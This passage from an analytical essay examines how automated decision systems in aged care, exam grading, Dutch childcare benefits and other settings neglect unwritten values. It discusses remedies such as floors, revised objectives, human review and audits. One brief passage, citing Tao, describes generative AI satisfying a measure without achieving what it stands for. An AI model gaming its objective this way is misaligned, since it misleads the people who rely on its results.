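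Unlike Robodebt, this system still includes a conversation, in which a trained assessor records the older person's needs. Algorithms then set the level of funding and the person's priority in the queue. The assessor cannot change the result, even if it seems clinically wrong, or act on anything the form doesn't cover. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) describes a complaint from the family of a woman with a progressive neurological disease, whom the system gave a wait of ten to eleven months.

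In his 26 October 2026 report on the system, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson called the health department's management of it unreasonable. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* quotes him as saying that a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent. Anderson recommended changing the law so that assessors can overrule the algorithm. The government has promised an independent review for the first half of 2027.

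Someone decided to remove assessors' power to override the algorithm's results. According to HelloCare (2026), a trade publication critical of the system, officials had told assessors they would be able to apply clinical judgement to the results, but this ability disappeared at launch without announcement. An aged care consultant who had helped design the assessment tool called the outcome a betrayal of the working group's intentions. The same algorithm with an override would have left assessors' discretion largely intact.

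The inquiry did not test whether the algorithm's classifications were clinically sound, so it can't show that assessors would do better. In Angelova and colleagues' study of a bail algorithm, most of the judges who overrode it did not do better than the algorithm. Services were also under strain before the software was introduced. In October 2025, about 113,150 people were waiting just for an assessment, so some older people would have faced long delays under any system.

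### Exam grades in England

In March 2020 the British government cancelled the summer's exams to slow the spread of Covid-19. In England these included GCSEs, which pupils usually take at 16, and A levels, which they take at 18 and which universities use to select students. The regulator, Ofqual, had to find another way to award grades. *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (Ofqual, 2020) states that the regulator aimed to be as fair as possible to pupils who had missed their exams and to keep grades worth about the same as in other years.

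Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each pupil would most likely have achieved, and for a ranking of the pupils in each subject. The teachers' grades were much higher than usual. At A level, they would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7 per cent in 2019 to 13.9 per cent, and the share of grades at B or above from 51.1 to 65 per cent. Almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed said they had predicted how pupils would perform on a good day.

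Grades would have risen even if no teacher had been optimistic. Suppose ten pupils each have a 70 per cent chance of a B and a 30 per cent chance of a C. The most likely grade for each is a B, so a teacher who follows the instructions exactly will award ten Bs. In an exam, about three would have got a C, but the teacher cannot know which three.

Ofqual's model predicted the spread of grades for each school in each subject. It started from the school's past results and adjusted them if that year's pupils had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. It then assigned the predicted grades in the order teachers had ranked the pupils. For example, a school might have a chemistry class of 20 and past results in which a tenth of pupils got an A, nobody got an A* and a twentieth failed. If the class had done about as well in earlier exams as those past pupils, the model would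 award two As and one fail. The pupil ranked first could not get an A*, however good their work, and the pupil ranked last would fail even if everyone in the class deserved to pass.

Ofqual's model gave more weight to teachers' grades when a school had fewer than 15 pupils in a subject, counting both the current entry and past results, because no statistical model can reliably predict the results of so few people. This was a sensible way to handle small samples, but teachers' grades tended to be generous, so a pupil in a small class had a better chance of a high grade than an equally able pupil in a large one. Private schools gained most from the exception because they teach more of their subjects in small groups.

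The model lowered about 39 per cent of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. Ofqual stressed that 96.4 per cent of the final grades were within one grade of the teacher's. But one grade can decide whether a pupil gets into their chosen university, so the figure did little to reassure those who had just lost a place. Pupils protested, and the government changed its policy on 17 August, four days after the results came out, according to the withdrawn guidance *Awarding qualifications in summer 2020* (2020). Each pupil received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

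### Two kinds of fairness

Pupils lost the chance to earn their own grade. Exams exist to measure what people know against a common standard, but they also let a pupil do better than the school's history or the teacher's opinion would suggest. No teacher or official had to uphold this value in a normal year, because it came with sitting the exam. When the pandemic stopped exams, the algorithm did not give pupils that chance back.

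Teachers' grades could not fully replace the exams either. They at least reflected each pupil's own work, but pupils whose teachers had underestimated them had no exam in which to show it. The grades also depended on how generously each school graded. Ofqual says its key purpose in using the model was to prevent this unfairness, and it compares the model with the checks that exam boards make every year on how schools mark coursework. The choice in 2020 was therefore partly between fairness between pupils at different schools and fairness to each pupil, and the model mostly favoured the first.

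The aim of limiting grade inflation was partly public, though Coyle describes it as unannounced. On 23 March 2020 the education secretary told Parliament in a written statement that grades would follow a similar pattern to other years. Few people seem to have grasped what this would mean for an individual pupil at a particular school.

Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found that the model's adjustments were similar across socio-economic groups, although a common charge is that it marked down poorer pupils. The model lowered better-off pupils' results more among the top grades and poorer pupils' results more among the lower grades. These averages don't rule out serious unfairness to an outstanding pupil at a school with poor past results, which was the complaint that many people found most compelling.

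In reversing its decision, the government gave up much of the official aim in order to respect teachers' judgements of individual pupils. TeachingTimes' *An Evaluation of Centre Assessment Grades From Summer 2020* (2021) reports Ofqual's later finding that teachers' grades were about half a grade higher on average than results in earlier years. Two-thirds of students had at least one A-level result raised. Pupils whose teachers had graded strictly gained less than those whose teachers had graded leniently.

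### Harsh law in the Netherlands

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials and judges took part in the decisions throughout and were often harsher than the facts required. The Dutch tax authority helps working parents pay for childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to the money. For more than a decade, until 2019, it wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters or made them repay ruinous sums over small mistakes. A parliamentary committee called this an unprecedented injustice in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

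The official aim was to pay the childcare allowance to people entitled to it and to stop fraud. The value that suffered was proportion, the idea that a small mistake should have a small penalty. Suppose a parent's childcare costs €10,000 a year. The allowance covers €8,000 and the parent must pay the other €2,000, but can prove paying only €1,500. A proportionate response would recalculate the allowance as 80 per cent of the €9,500 in proven costs, which is €7,600, and the parent would owe €400. The tax authority instead decided that parents who had not paid their full contribution were entitled to nothing, so this parent would have had to repay the whole €8,000.

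This all-or-nothing rule was an interpretation of the law and could be applied without a computer. The law had no general clause allowing exceptions for hardship. Parents who appealed usually lost, because the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's interpretation until October 2019. In 2017, one of the tax authority's own lawyers warned that it had acted unlawfully in one group of cases, but her superiors did not follow her advice.

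From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and officials examined those with the highest scores. The model took account of whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the country's data protection authority later found to be discriminatory. The model affected which families officials examined, but not how much those families had to repay. If the tax authority had picked the same number of files at random, a parent with €500 of unproven payments would still have faced a bill for €8,000.

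Of the systems described here, the Dutch risk model is the closest to modern machine learning. Robodebt's central step was simple division, and Ofqual's model used fairly ordinary statistics, so neither can show how a system that learns from data, or a language model that reads a claimant's letter, would treat the same people. A language model might have detected from a letter that someone had started work in the middle of the year. But Robodebt's rules would still have required the person to prove it, however well the model read the letter.

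### Automatic enrolment for free school meals

Governments set up inquiries when something has gone badly wrong, so inquiry reports can't be used to estimate how often automation erodes values. Nobody has a reason to investigate an office where software made life easier for claimants. For years before Robodebt, Australia's benefits department used computers to match tax and benefit records and had officers follow up the results, and this earlier system attracted far less attention.

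Automation strengthened a secondary value in the United States' free school lunch program, whose official aim is to feed children from poor families. Parents traditionally had to report their income to the school on a form, and some would rather go without the meals than tell the school they were poor. In 2004 Congress required school districts to enrol children automatically if their household received food stamps, a benefit for buying groceries. Officials compare the list of households on food stamps with the list of pupils, and any child who appears on both gets free meals. Parents only have to act if they want to refuse.

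Like Robodebt, the school meals system matches two sets of government records and makes a decision without talking to anyone. But failing to respond under Robodebt led to a debt, while a child whose parent ignores the school meals letter still gets a free lunch. A family that the matching misses can fill in the old form. The matching also relies on officials' existing decision about the family's income, whereas Robodebt inferred fortnightly earnings from an annual total.

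The old procedure had done little to protect parents from embarrassment, so in this case the software did not replace staff who had been protecting them. Automatic enrolment also has limited benefits. Parents must still apply for food stamps, where they may feel the same shame, and poor families who don't receive food stamps must still declare their income to the school. Other children can still find out who eats for free, depending on how the school runs its canteen.

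## Surveys, plans and public statements about unwritten aims

Inquiries usually identify a value only after its loss has hurt somebody. An institution could act sooner if it recorded its values before automating, since designers are unlikely to put a value into an objective function if nobody has told them about it. A 1993 law requires most US federal agencies to publish annual performance plans with goals for their programmes. Researchers have searched these plans for values outside the agencies' official missions.

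### Freedom of information in US performance plans

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. For most agencies, providing this access is what Rosenbloom calls a mission-extrinsic value. Piotrowski and Rosenbloom (2002), in *Nonmission-Based Values in Results-Oriented Public Management*, found that agencies' performance plans "overwhelmingly ignore" it. Yet it should be one of the easiest such values to plan for, because the law requires it and agencies can readily measure how well they comply. Piotrowski and Rosenbloom concluded that a focus on results may weaken commitment to such values without anyone deciding that they matter less.

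A plan can omit a duty that staff still carry out, so how agencies applied the Act also matters. Piotrowski's *Governmental transparency and the National Performance Review* examined this during a federal reform programme of the 1990s and found that the push for performance management sometimes reduced transparency.

Two decades after the first study, the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS, 2022) repeated the search. It looked for plans from 117 departments and agencies and found 58 plans or reports, published between January 2020 and August 2021.

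| What the plan or report contained | Number out of 58 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of the Act | 24 | 41% |
| Specific goals for freedom of information | 14 | 24% |
| Specific results | 12 | 21% |
| Specific measures | 10 | 17% |

Even the plans that included the value often used a proxy for it. The Department of Energy's goal was to cut its backlog of requests by 3 per cent a year. At that rate, an office with a backlog of 1,000 requests would still have about 740 after ten years, and it could meet the target by quickly refusing difficult requests. The Surface Transportation Board's goal, that the public can obtain information about the board and its work, is closer to the purpose of the Act but harder to quantify.

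Agencies have to answer Freedom of Information Act requests whether or not their plans mention the Act. An official at the Securities and Exchange Commission told the Office of Government Information Services that the freedom of information office was on the agency's support side, not its mission side, but had never felt like a lesser office. That office could tell a programmer about the duty even if the Commission's plan left it out. Nobody has a similar job of defending unwritten habits, such as accepting a late form from a bereaved claimant.

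### Openness as a stated value

Agencies' plans can change when a president insists on a value. In January 2009 Barack Obama committed his administration to unprecedented openness, and agencies later had to write open government plans every two years. *Levels of Value Integration in Federal Agencies' Mission and Value Statements* (Rosenbloom, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2018) analysed 337 ordinary performance plans from 24 major agencies, covering the financial years 2001 to 2016, to test whether this commitment appeared in them.

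*Is Open Government a Performance Target of U.S. Federal Agencies?*, a summary of the research by Piotrowski, describes how the researchers counted keywords in four categories: transparency, participation, collaboration and open government itself. A keyword had "high integration" if the agency included it in at least one performance measure, and "partial integration" if it appeared only elsewhere in the plan.

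Mentions of transparency rose from 393 in 2008 to 602 in 2012, then fell to 483 by the end of Obama's presidency. If all 24 agencies produced a plan in each of those years, the averages were roughly 16, 25 and 20 per plan. Piotrowski suggests that agency heads may have felt they had done enough, or that Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about government surveillance reduced enthusiasm for transparency. The study did not test these explanations. Mentions of collaboration kept rising while mentions of transparency fell, so the agencies did not simply lose interest in the whole subject.

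Only one of the 24 agencies, the National Archives, treated openness as part of its mission, and it set targets for openness far more often than the others did. Seven more listed at least one kind of openness among their values, but they were no more likely to include openness in their performance plans than agencies that had never claimed to value it. Piotrowski suggests that managers may avoid setting targets because doing so is risky and brings them little reward, or that the agencies may not hold the value and may have listed it to win public approval. A designer who copied an agency's published values into an objective function could therefore give weight to something its staff rarely act on.

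Keyword counts are a rough measure, because an agency might promise to listen to local residents without using any of the keywords. A target that includes the right word can also mislead. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour recount that in 2017 automated scripts submitted millions of comments to the Federal Communications Commission on its internet rules, many in the names of citizens who had not written them. Under a plan that measured participation by the number of comments, this would have counted as a great success.

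### What managers report and prefer

An office without a written record might ask its managers what it values, but Hwang (2020), in *Managing for Performance*, gives a reason for caution. Hwang looked for efficiency, service quality, customer satisfaction and social equity in the performance reports of the 23 largest federal agencies for 2013 and 2017. Government surveys of 2,762 managers in 2013 and 3,114 in 2017 showed how far the managers thought their agencies' measures reflected those values.

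Being close to the measurement process did not reliably make managers more accurate. It could lead them to overestimate or underestimate a value's place in the measures, depending on how Hwang defined closeness. Hwang treats the gap between a manager's view and the published report as the manager's bias, but some managers may have known about measures the report left out.

In other surveys, managers choose between conflicting values. One survey, conducted online in January 2024, put six yes-or-no questions to 484 managers living in the United States. Each question set two of three kinds of value against each other: managerial values such as efficiency, political values such as responsiveness to citizens, and legal values such as equal treatment. One question was whether a city manager should approve a feasibility study for a road through wetlands because that route was expected to be the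 most cost-effective. Another was whether a public manager should enforce a new citizens' initiative even if it violated minority rights.

Each kind of value was available in four of the six questions, so a manager with no preference would have chosen each about a third of the time. Legal options made up 47 per cent of the choices, political options 34 per cent and managerial options 19 per cent. Nearly a third of the managers never chose a managerial option. Three-quarters of the managers surveyed worked for businesses and only 16 per cent in the public sector, but their sector made no clear difference to how often they chose each kind of value.

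These answers suggest that experienced managers care about much besides efficiency, at least when they don't have to give anything up for it. But the questions touched on political controversies, and a separate analysis found that political ideology was the strongest influence on the answers. A preference for wetlands over a cheaper road might reflect someone's environmental views more than how they would run an office.

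Yes-or-no questions also can't supply the weight that an objective function needs. To find out how much benefits office staff value a hearing, a survey could ask whether they would keep the half-hour interview if it delayed each decision by two days, then five, then ten. The delay at which they gave up the interview would suggest a value for *w*, although they might behave differently with a real queue at the counter.

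### Mathematicians state their aims

Few institutions have to list their unwritten aims before they automate. Mathematicians began listing theirs in 2026 because AI had become able to solve major open problems. Their case involves automated research rather than administrative decisions, so a bad proof does not deprive anyone of benefits or liberty. But it shows a profession trying to describe values it had long taken for granted.

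The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) grew out of a September 2025 conference of about 60 mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists. A working group of 16 spent eight months writing it and took comments from other mathematicians. The International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and the declaration's *Signatories* page lists 4,487 names.

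According to the declaration, a proof should make people certain of a result and help them understand why it is true. Named authors should take the credit and answer for mistakes. Anyone with enough patience should be able to check an argument without proprietary knowledge or equipment. Mathematicians should judge work by its depth, difficulty and significance, and should choose the direction of their own research. The declaration warns that AI threatens all these values. For example, researchers may come to favour questions that machines can handle over questions that experts consider important.

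The declaration also asks mathematicians to consider whether preserving these values may be worth a delay in getting results. It thereby acknowledges a trade-off, which few mission statements do, but doesn't suggest how long a delay would be too long.

*Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) explains how mathematicians managed for so long without a list of their goals. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, names seven, including solving problems, developing theories, training students and creating works of lasting beauty. In the past, progress towards one goal usually brought progress towards the others. Someone who solved a hard problem would often invent a technique that other researchers used, students learned and somebody eventually put in a textbook. Mathematicians could therefore use solved problems as a proxy for progress towards all their goals and leave the other goals unstated.

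Tao argues that goals which used to advance together can stop doing so when people optimise heavily for one of them. AI makes this more likely for two reasons. Generative AI optimises for output that looks satisfactory, so it is unusually good at finding ways to satisfy a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. AI companies also have a financial incentive to pursue achievements that are easier to advertise, such as solving a famous problem rather than writing a good textbook.

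### Rewriting a goal five times

Tao shows how much a simple goal can leave out by starting with "solve as many unsolved problems as possible" and looking for ways to meet it that would disappoint mathematicians. The first is to produce many wrong proofs, so the second version of the goal requires verification. A computer can verify a proof that no human understands, so the third version requires clear communication. A clear proof is of little use if nobody absorbs it, so the fourth requires other mathematicians to digest and accept it. The fifth also requires the result to become part of the standard theory that students learn.

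A benefits office could do the same exercise before it automates. The goal "close as many claims as possible" would reward wrong decisions. "Close claims correctly" would permit refusal letters that nobody can follow, and adding a requirement for a clear explanation would still permit a decision made without hearing the claimant. The exercise can't reveal values that nobody involved can imagine losing, but it needs no special expertise and costs little.

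One of Tao's examples is the value of rough passages in proofs written by people. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful step often shows where the author struggled, and therefore where the reader should slow down. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought partly by working through his difficult papers. AI can smooth out such passages along with the typing errors, leaving a text that is easy to read but hard to learn from. Authors hadn't left the rough passages in to teach anyone, so helping readers learn was a latent function in Merton's sense until somebody noticed it.

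AI could solve problems without adding to what people understand, in which case mathematicians would know at least as much as before. Or it could produce so many proofs that checking them takes up the time people would have spent on learning and teaching. Suppose mathematicians produce 100 results a year and can absorb 90. If AI raises production to 1,000, the number of unabsorbed results grows by 910 a year instead of 10, and readers must also search through many more results to find the ones that matter. Tao calls this "proof indigestion". Websites such as the Erdős problems database already hold dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of which no expert has volunteered to check. Tao acknowledges that long proofs and overworked referees were a problem before AI.

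The later stages depend on other people accepting a result, which authors and their tools can encourage but can't optimise by themselves. Rather than propose a better score for AI systems to maximise, Tao suggests that authors should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This rule protects understanding without requiring anyone to express it as a number.

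### Disagreement over the main goal

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that thousands of AI agents had taken 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, as The Straits Times' *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field* reports. The company's paper was 166 pages long but contained little of the explanation mathematicians normally provide, according to Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*.

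Three days later, 25 Fields Medallists issued a declaration, which Tao (2026) published with a short introduction in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The medallists argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the primary goal of conceptual understanding. Famous problems used to mark progress because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss, simplify and teach. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compared using AI to being flown to the summit of Everest instead of climbing it.

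The medallists went further than Tao's essay by ranking the goals. Tao regretted that they had not had time to consult as widely as the Leiden group had. More than 7,000 people signed the medallists' statement within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), but the ranking drew objections.

Timothy Gowers, another Fields Medallist, agreed with much of the declaration but refused to sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*, Gowers (2026) describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who want above all to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that end, to those who want understanding and value problems as a means to it. He thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and worries that the declaration could be read to mean that many of these mathematicians have the wrong temperament.

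As long as solutions and understanding came together, these mathematicians could work alongside each other without settling which mattered more, much like the supporters of Coyle's loan scheme. Tao hopes that making values explicit will strengthen mathematics, as the crisis over its logical foundations did in the early twentieth century. That crisis produced standard rules of reasoning that mathematicians can share whatever their goals, but a ranking of those goals is harder to agree on because it puts some people's main reason for doing mathematics second.

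A list of aims can also become outdated. In a response published in Proofs and Prompts, Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. Mathematicians already accept proofs that rely on computers, and one famous classification runs to thousands of pages, more than any individual can fully absorb. If Nguyen is right, a strict rule written in 2026 about what people must understand could exclude work that later mathematicians consider normal.

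### Stated values and the speaker's own interests

The declarations describe what mathematicians think their field is for, which may differ from what it has rewarded. Tao says that mathematicians often consider refereeing less prestigious than proving theorems, although refereeing helps turn one person's result into shared understanding. He wants the profession to give less credit for being first to solve a problem and more for explaining and checking results. This change would hardly be necessary if understanding had been the main goal in practice. An AI system trained on the profession's past prizes and appointments might therefore learn to value solutions more than the medallists say they do.

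Mathematicians also have a personal interest in the outcome. The Hindustan Times article asks whether they are "talking their own book out of fear". People who are admired for proving what others can't may well want to believe, once machines can do it too, that proving was never the main point. Their opponents have interests as well. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) remarks that employees of AI start-ups are heavily over-represented among those who announce the end of human mathematics.

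Gowers discloses interests on both sides. OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him. The company's progress has also removed one of the main reasons for his own group's research, which tried to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it.

A self-interested argument can still be correct, so it helps to look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker. Tao, for instance, claims that many applications of mathematics become feasible only after people have fully digested the underlying theory. Researchers could test this by tracking whether engineers manage to use AI-generated results that nobody has digested.

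Similarly, benefits officers who insist that claimants need to talk to a person are also defending their own jobs. Claimants have no such jobs to protect, so their opinions would be better evidence of whether the interview matters to them. But they may hesitate to criticise an office that decides their income. They also have no international union to endorse their declarations, so an institution that relied on public statements to learn its unwritten values would hear mostly from well-organised professions.

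## Evidence on ways to protect secondary values

An institution that knows its secondary values can try to protect them when software makes its decisions by limiting what the software may give up, revising the objective, keeping people in the process, consulting the public, or checking the results. It can also decide not to automate. Some of these remedies have mathematical support, while the evidence for others comes from experiments and from institutions that have tried them.

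### Minimum levels

One simple protection is a minimum level, or floor, for each value the objective leaves out. Without floors, the software in the imaginary benefits office reduced fair hearings and public trust to zero, which left utility at 14.1.

Suppose the office now requires at least 4 for hearings and 4 for trust. The budget limits the sum of the squares to 100, and these floors use 32 of it. The software splits the other 68 equally between money recovered and cases closed, which gives each of them √34, or about 5.83. The office ends at (5.83, 5.83, 4, 4), with a utility of 19.7, close to the best possible 20.

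| Floor for hearings and for trust | Money and cases, each | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.07 | 14.1 |
| 2 | 6.78 | 17.6 |
| 4 | 5.83 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 16 |

Any floor between about 2.3 and 6.7 leaves the office better off than the 18 it started with, so the choice doesn't have to be exact. But nothing leads the software to exceed a floor, so hearings fall from 6 to 4 and stay there.

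Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse a stricter rule, under which the system must leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so any gain in the score is a real gain. With hearings and trust fixed at 6, the office's score and its utility both rise by about 1.5. The rule also leaves past neglect uncorrected, so an office that started with hearings and trust at 1 would keep them there. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider the rule hard to apply because the omitted attributes are probably numerous and nobody has a full list of them.

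A floor also requires a way to measure the value it protects, and designers often left that value out because it was hard to measure. Suppose the office measures hearings by interview length, and the software meets the target with half-hour calls of mostly recorded announcements. If the office measures both hearings and trust at 4 when their true level is 1, the software can push money and cases up to 7 each. Utility then falls to 16, while every report shows that the office has met its floors.

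Minimum standards are easier to enforce when the institution can express a value as an entitlement, such as the right to speak with an officer before any refusal. An inspector can count the refusals made without a conversation, but can't tell from that count whether officers listened in the conversations that did happen.

### Regular revision of the objective

People can also change the objective as they see its effects. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's interactive model, people inspect the state of the world at regular intervals. They then give the robot a new objective, keep the old one or switch the robot off.

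Regular reviews alone do not guarantee that omitted values are protected. Before the first review, a robot could destroy much of an omitted value for a tiny gain in its score, so the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces an omitted value only to free resources for something in its objective.

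With an efficient robot, people should reward whatever matters most to them at the time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell measure this by an attribute's *sensitivity*, the utility gained from a little more of it divided by the resources this uses. In the benefits office, an attribute at level *s* has sensitivity 1/(2*s*), which at the start is 0.25 for money, 0.125 for cases and about 0.083 for hearings and trust. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 shows that small improvements in the score also improve utility if the objective covers the most sensitive attributes and values them as people do. Money and cases are therefore the right objective at first, but people should switch to rewarding hearings and trust once money and cases reach higher levels than these.

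People can reach the best possible state if they revise the objective regularly and keep the attributes it omits fixed. At each review, the new objective covers the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one. In the benefits office, the first objective would cover money and hearings, which would settle at 4.9 each while cases stayed at 4 and trust at 6. The second would cover cases and trust, which would settle at 5.1 each. Utility would rise from 18 to 19.8 under the first objective and to almost exactly 20 under the second.

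This result assumes that the people who revise the objective can see every attribute, including those the software ignores, and know how much they care about each one. It also assumes that they act before the system has changed much and that the system doesn't hinder them. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week, so an annual review would have come after about a million of them. Managers who had come to judge the office by its closed cases might also see no reason to revise the objective.

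### Human reviewers

Many laws try to protect people by keeping a human involved in each decision. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, fourteen stress that staff must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

Green concludes that people rarely provide the protection these policies promise. Some trust algorithms too much. Police in London believed a facial recognition system's matches about three times as often as the matches were correct. Others reject good advice, as when US judges jailed defendants despite recommendations to release them. Explaining how an algorithm reached its answer can increase people's trust in it even when the answer is wrong. Training reduces excessive trust but doesn't eliminate it.

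In experiments simulating bail and sentencing decisions, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. If an institution adds a reviewer to supply the values its software lacks, the software may therefore draw the reviewer's attention away from those values. For example, a benefits officer whose screen displays "16 days late: refuse" may think about the deadline before the claimant's bereavement.

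Much of the other evidence is based on how accurate reviewers' predictions are, and by that standard the Virginia judges' leniency towards the young would be a mistake. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) addresses a similar problem in college admissions, where reviewers weigh several criteria and no single answer is correct. Its field experiment examines whether a different algorithmic score would change a reviewer's decision about the same applicant. This can show how much reviewers rely on the score, but not which values they bring to the decision.

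Human oversight can also shift blame to people with little control over the system. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a facial recognition error, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work, even though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green argues that the chief and the companies that supplied the technology bore more responsibility than the officers who used it.

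Newer research hasn't settled how well oversight works. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI and judicial decisions, cites an experiment in which people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites an earlier review that rated more than half of the studies it covered as at serious risk of bias. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), which examines how developers supervise software agents, finds that most research on oversight is conceptual or based on artificial checking tasks, so little of it shows what people do in real workplaces.

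*Beyond accuracy* (2026) argues that people who review AI decisions in public services can't correct the ones that never reach them. It bases this on a test of how a procedure selects outputs for review, and didn't observe any reviewers. Suppose the benefits office sends officers only the cases in which its software has low confidence. A form that is 16 days late clearly breaks the 14-day rule, so the software refuses it automatically and no officer learns about the bereavement. The office could avoid this by sending every first late form to an officer, regardless of the software's confidence.

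Reviewers can also undermine a value the institution meant to promote. Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, consider job centres that use an algorithm to decide who should receive training. If the government wants to help carers return to work, the algorithm might recommend 100 people, including 20 who care for relatives. Reviewers allowed to reject one recommendation in ten might reject 10 carers who seem unlikely to find work, if they think the aim is simply to get as many people as possible into jobs. Half the carers would then lose their places. In an experiment on a standard dataset, Tschiatschek and colleagues found that reviewers could have a large effect even when they could change only a few decisions. They recommend telling reviewers which values the system should serve, which requires someone to state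 those values first.

Green mentions several ways to improve oversight. One is to ask people for a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's suggestion, which has improved results in some experiments. In the benefits office, officers would read the claimant's letter before the software displayed its answer. This would take up some of the time the office hoped to save.

### Public participation in kidney allocation

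People outside an institution can help choose the formula as well as review its results. Data & Society, a research institute, describes the redesign of US kidney allocation as one of the few real examples of public deliberation over a morally important algorithm. David Robinson, who studies how institutions govern algorithms, describes the redesign in his book *Voices in the Code*.

According to Stanford HAI's *Evolution of an Algorithm* (2020), a report of a talk by Robinson, the old system often matched kidneys and patients badly. A young donor's kidney might go to an elderly patient with few years to live, while a young patient might receive an old kidney and soon need another. In 2003 the United Network for Organ Sharing, the non-profit that runs the system, began revising it. Early proposals aimed to maximise the total years of life patients gained from transplants.

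This objective left out fairness to older patients. If a kidney would give a 30-year-old 15 extra years of life and a 65-year-old 6, the formula would favour the younger patient even when the older one had waited much longer. In February 2007, surgeons, nurses, data scientists, transplant recipients and living donors discussed the proposal at an all-day meeting, as Robinson recounts in Tech Policy Press' *Voices in the Code*. During the public debates, a patient with an inherited kidney disease objected that the plan would penalise people who had kept their kidneys working for longer through healthy habits, because they would be older, and so lower on the list, by the time they needed a transplant.

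As a compromise, the planners then proposed reserving the fifth of kidneys likely to last longest for the patients likely to live longest, and matching most other kidneys to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. The federal government argued that this broke the law against age discrimination. The formula that took effect on 4 December 2014 limited such matching to a fifth of kidneys and gave waiting time a much larger role. The planners gave up some of the years of life that transplants could have added in order to treat patients more equally.

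The patients' arguments supported this change, but the government's legal objection also helped block the compromise, so it is hard to tell how much participation achieved by itself. The public debated age at length but paid less attention to the boundaries that determined which patients were offered an organ first. Waiting times differed between areas by up to a factor of 20, and wealthy patients could join several lists. In 2017 Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who urgently needed a lung, sued over these boundaries, and the network later replaced them with distance from the donor's hospital.

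Years of open debate had also failed to resolve a racial disparity in access to the waiting list. Doctors used equations that gave Black patients higher estimates of kidney function, which delayed their entry to the list. The transplant network did not consult on restoring their lost waiting time until 2022. OPTN's *Kidney Committee Meeting Summary* (2022) records 199 comments on the proposal.

The network has also asked people to help set the weights in its formula. OPTN's *Kidney Report on Public AHP Prioritization* (2022) describes an exercise in which 431 participants compared pairs of attributes presented as patient profiles. For example, if they considered medical urgency twice as important as waiting time, and waiting time twice as important as distance, the weights would be in the ratio 4:2:1, or about 57, 29 and 14 per cent. The exercise was part of a plan to give each patient a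 single composite score. HRSA's *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys and Pancreata Committee Update* said the transplant community would be able to see each attribute's weight.

A benefits office could set its own weights in this way, but it might find participation harder to organise. Kidney patients have charities to speak for them. The American Kidney Fund's *Finalized change to OPTN calculation for deceased donor kidneys is a win* reports that the charity commented in favour of a later change to the index of donor-kidney quality. Benefit claimants may have no such support, and few offices would spend eleven years on a formula. No one designed a second kidney formula without the public, so there is no direct comparison to show how much participation improved the result.

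### Audits against several values

An audit can reveal losses that nobody foresaw when designing the formula. An MIT Sloan Management Review article recommends that institutions examine random samples of a system's decisions and audit its procedures for transparency and fairness. It argues that these measures would very likely have prevented the Robodebt scandal. But Robodebt's officials continued despite many warnings, so they might have ignored an audit too.

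Random sampling finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones. If a fifth of the debts a system issues are false, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include some. If the system ignores a bereavement in 1 per cent of cases, a sample of 50 has about a 60 per cent chance of including none of them. Auditors would need to check about 300 cases to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. Many implicit values concern unusual cases like these, so auditors should search for them deliberately, which is possible only if the records identify them.

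*De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) points out that automation also weakens an organisation's existing checks. Frontline staff use common sense to catch bad instructions before they harm a customer, and an auditor can ask them why they made a decision. Software may not record the reasons for a decision. Complaints can partly make up for this by alerting auditors to values they hadn't thought of. MIT Sloan Management Review therefore recommends that people affected by automated decisions be able to take their concerns to a person.

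### Impact assessments in European law

The European Union's AI Act will require many institutions to consider possible harms before they start using an AI system. This requirement, in Article 27, applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that plan to use most kinds of high-risk AI. It also applies to companies that use AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance.

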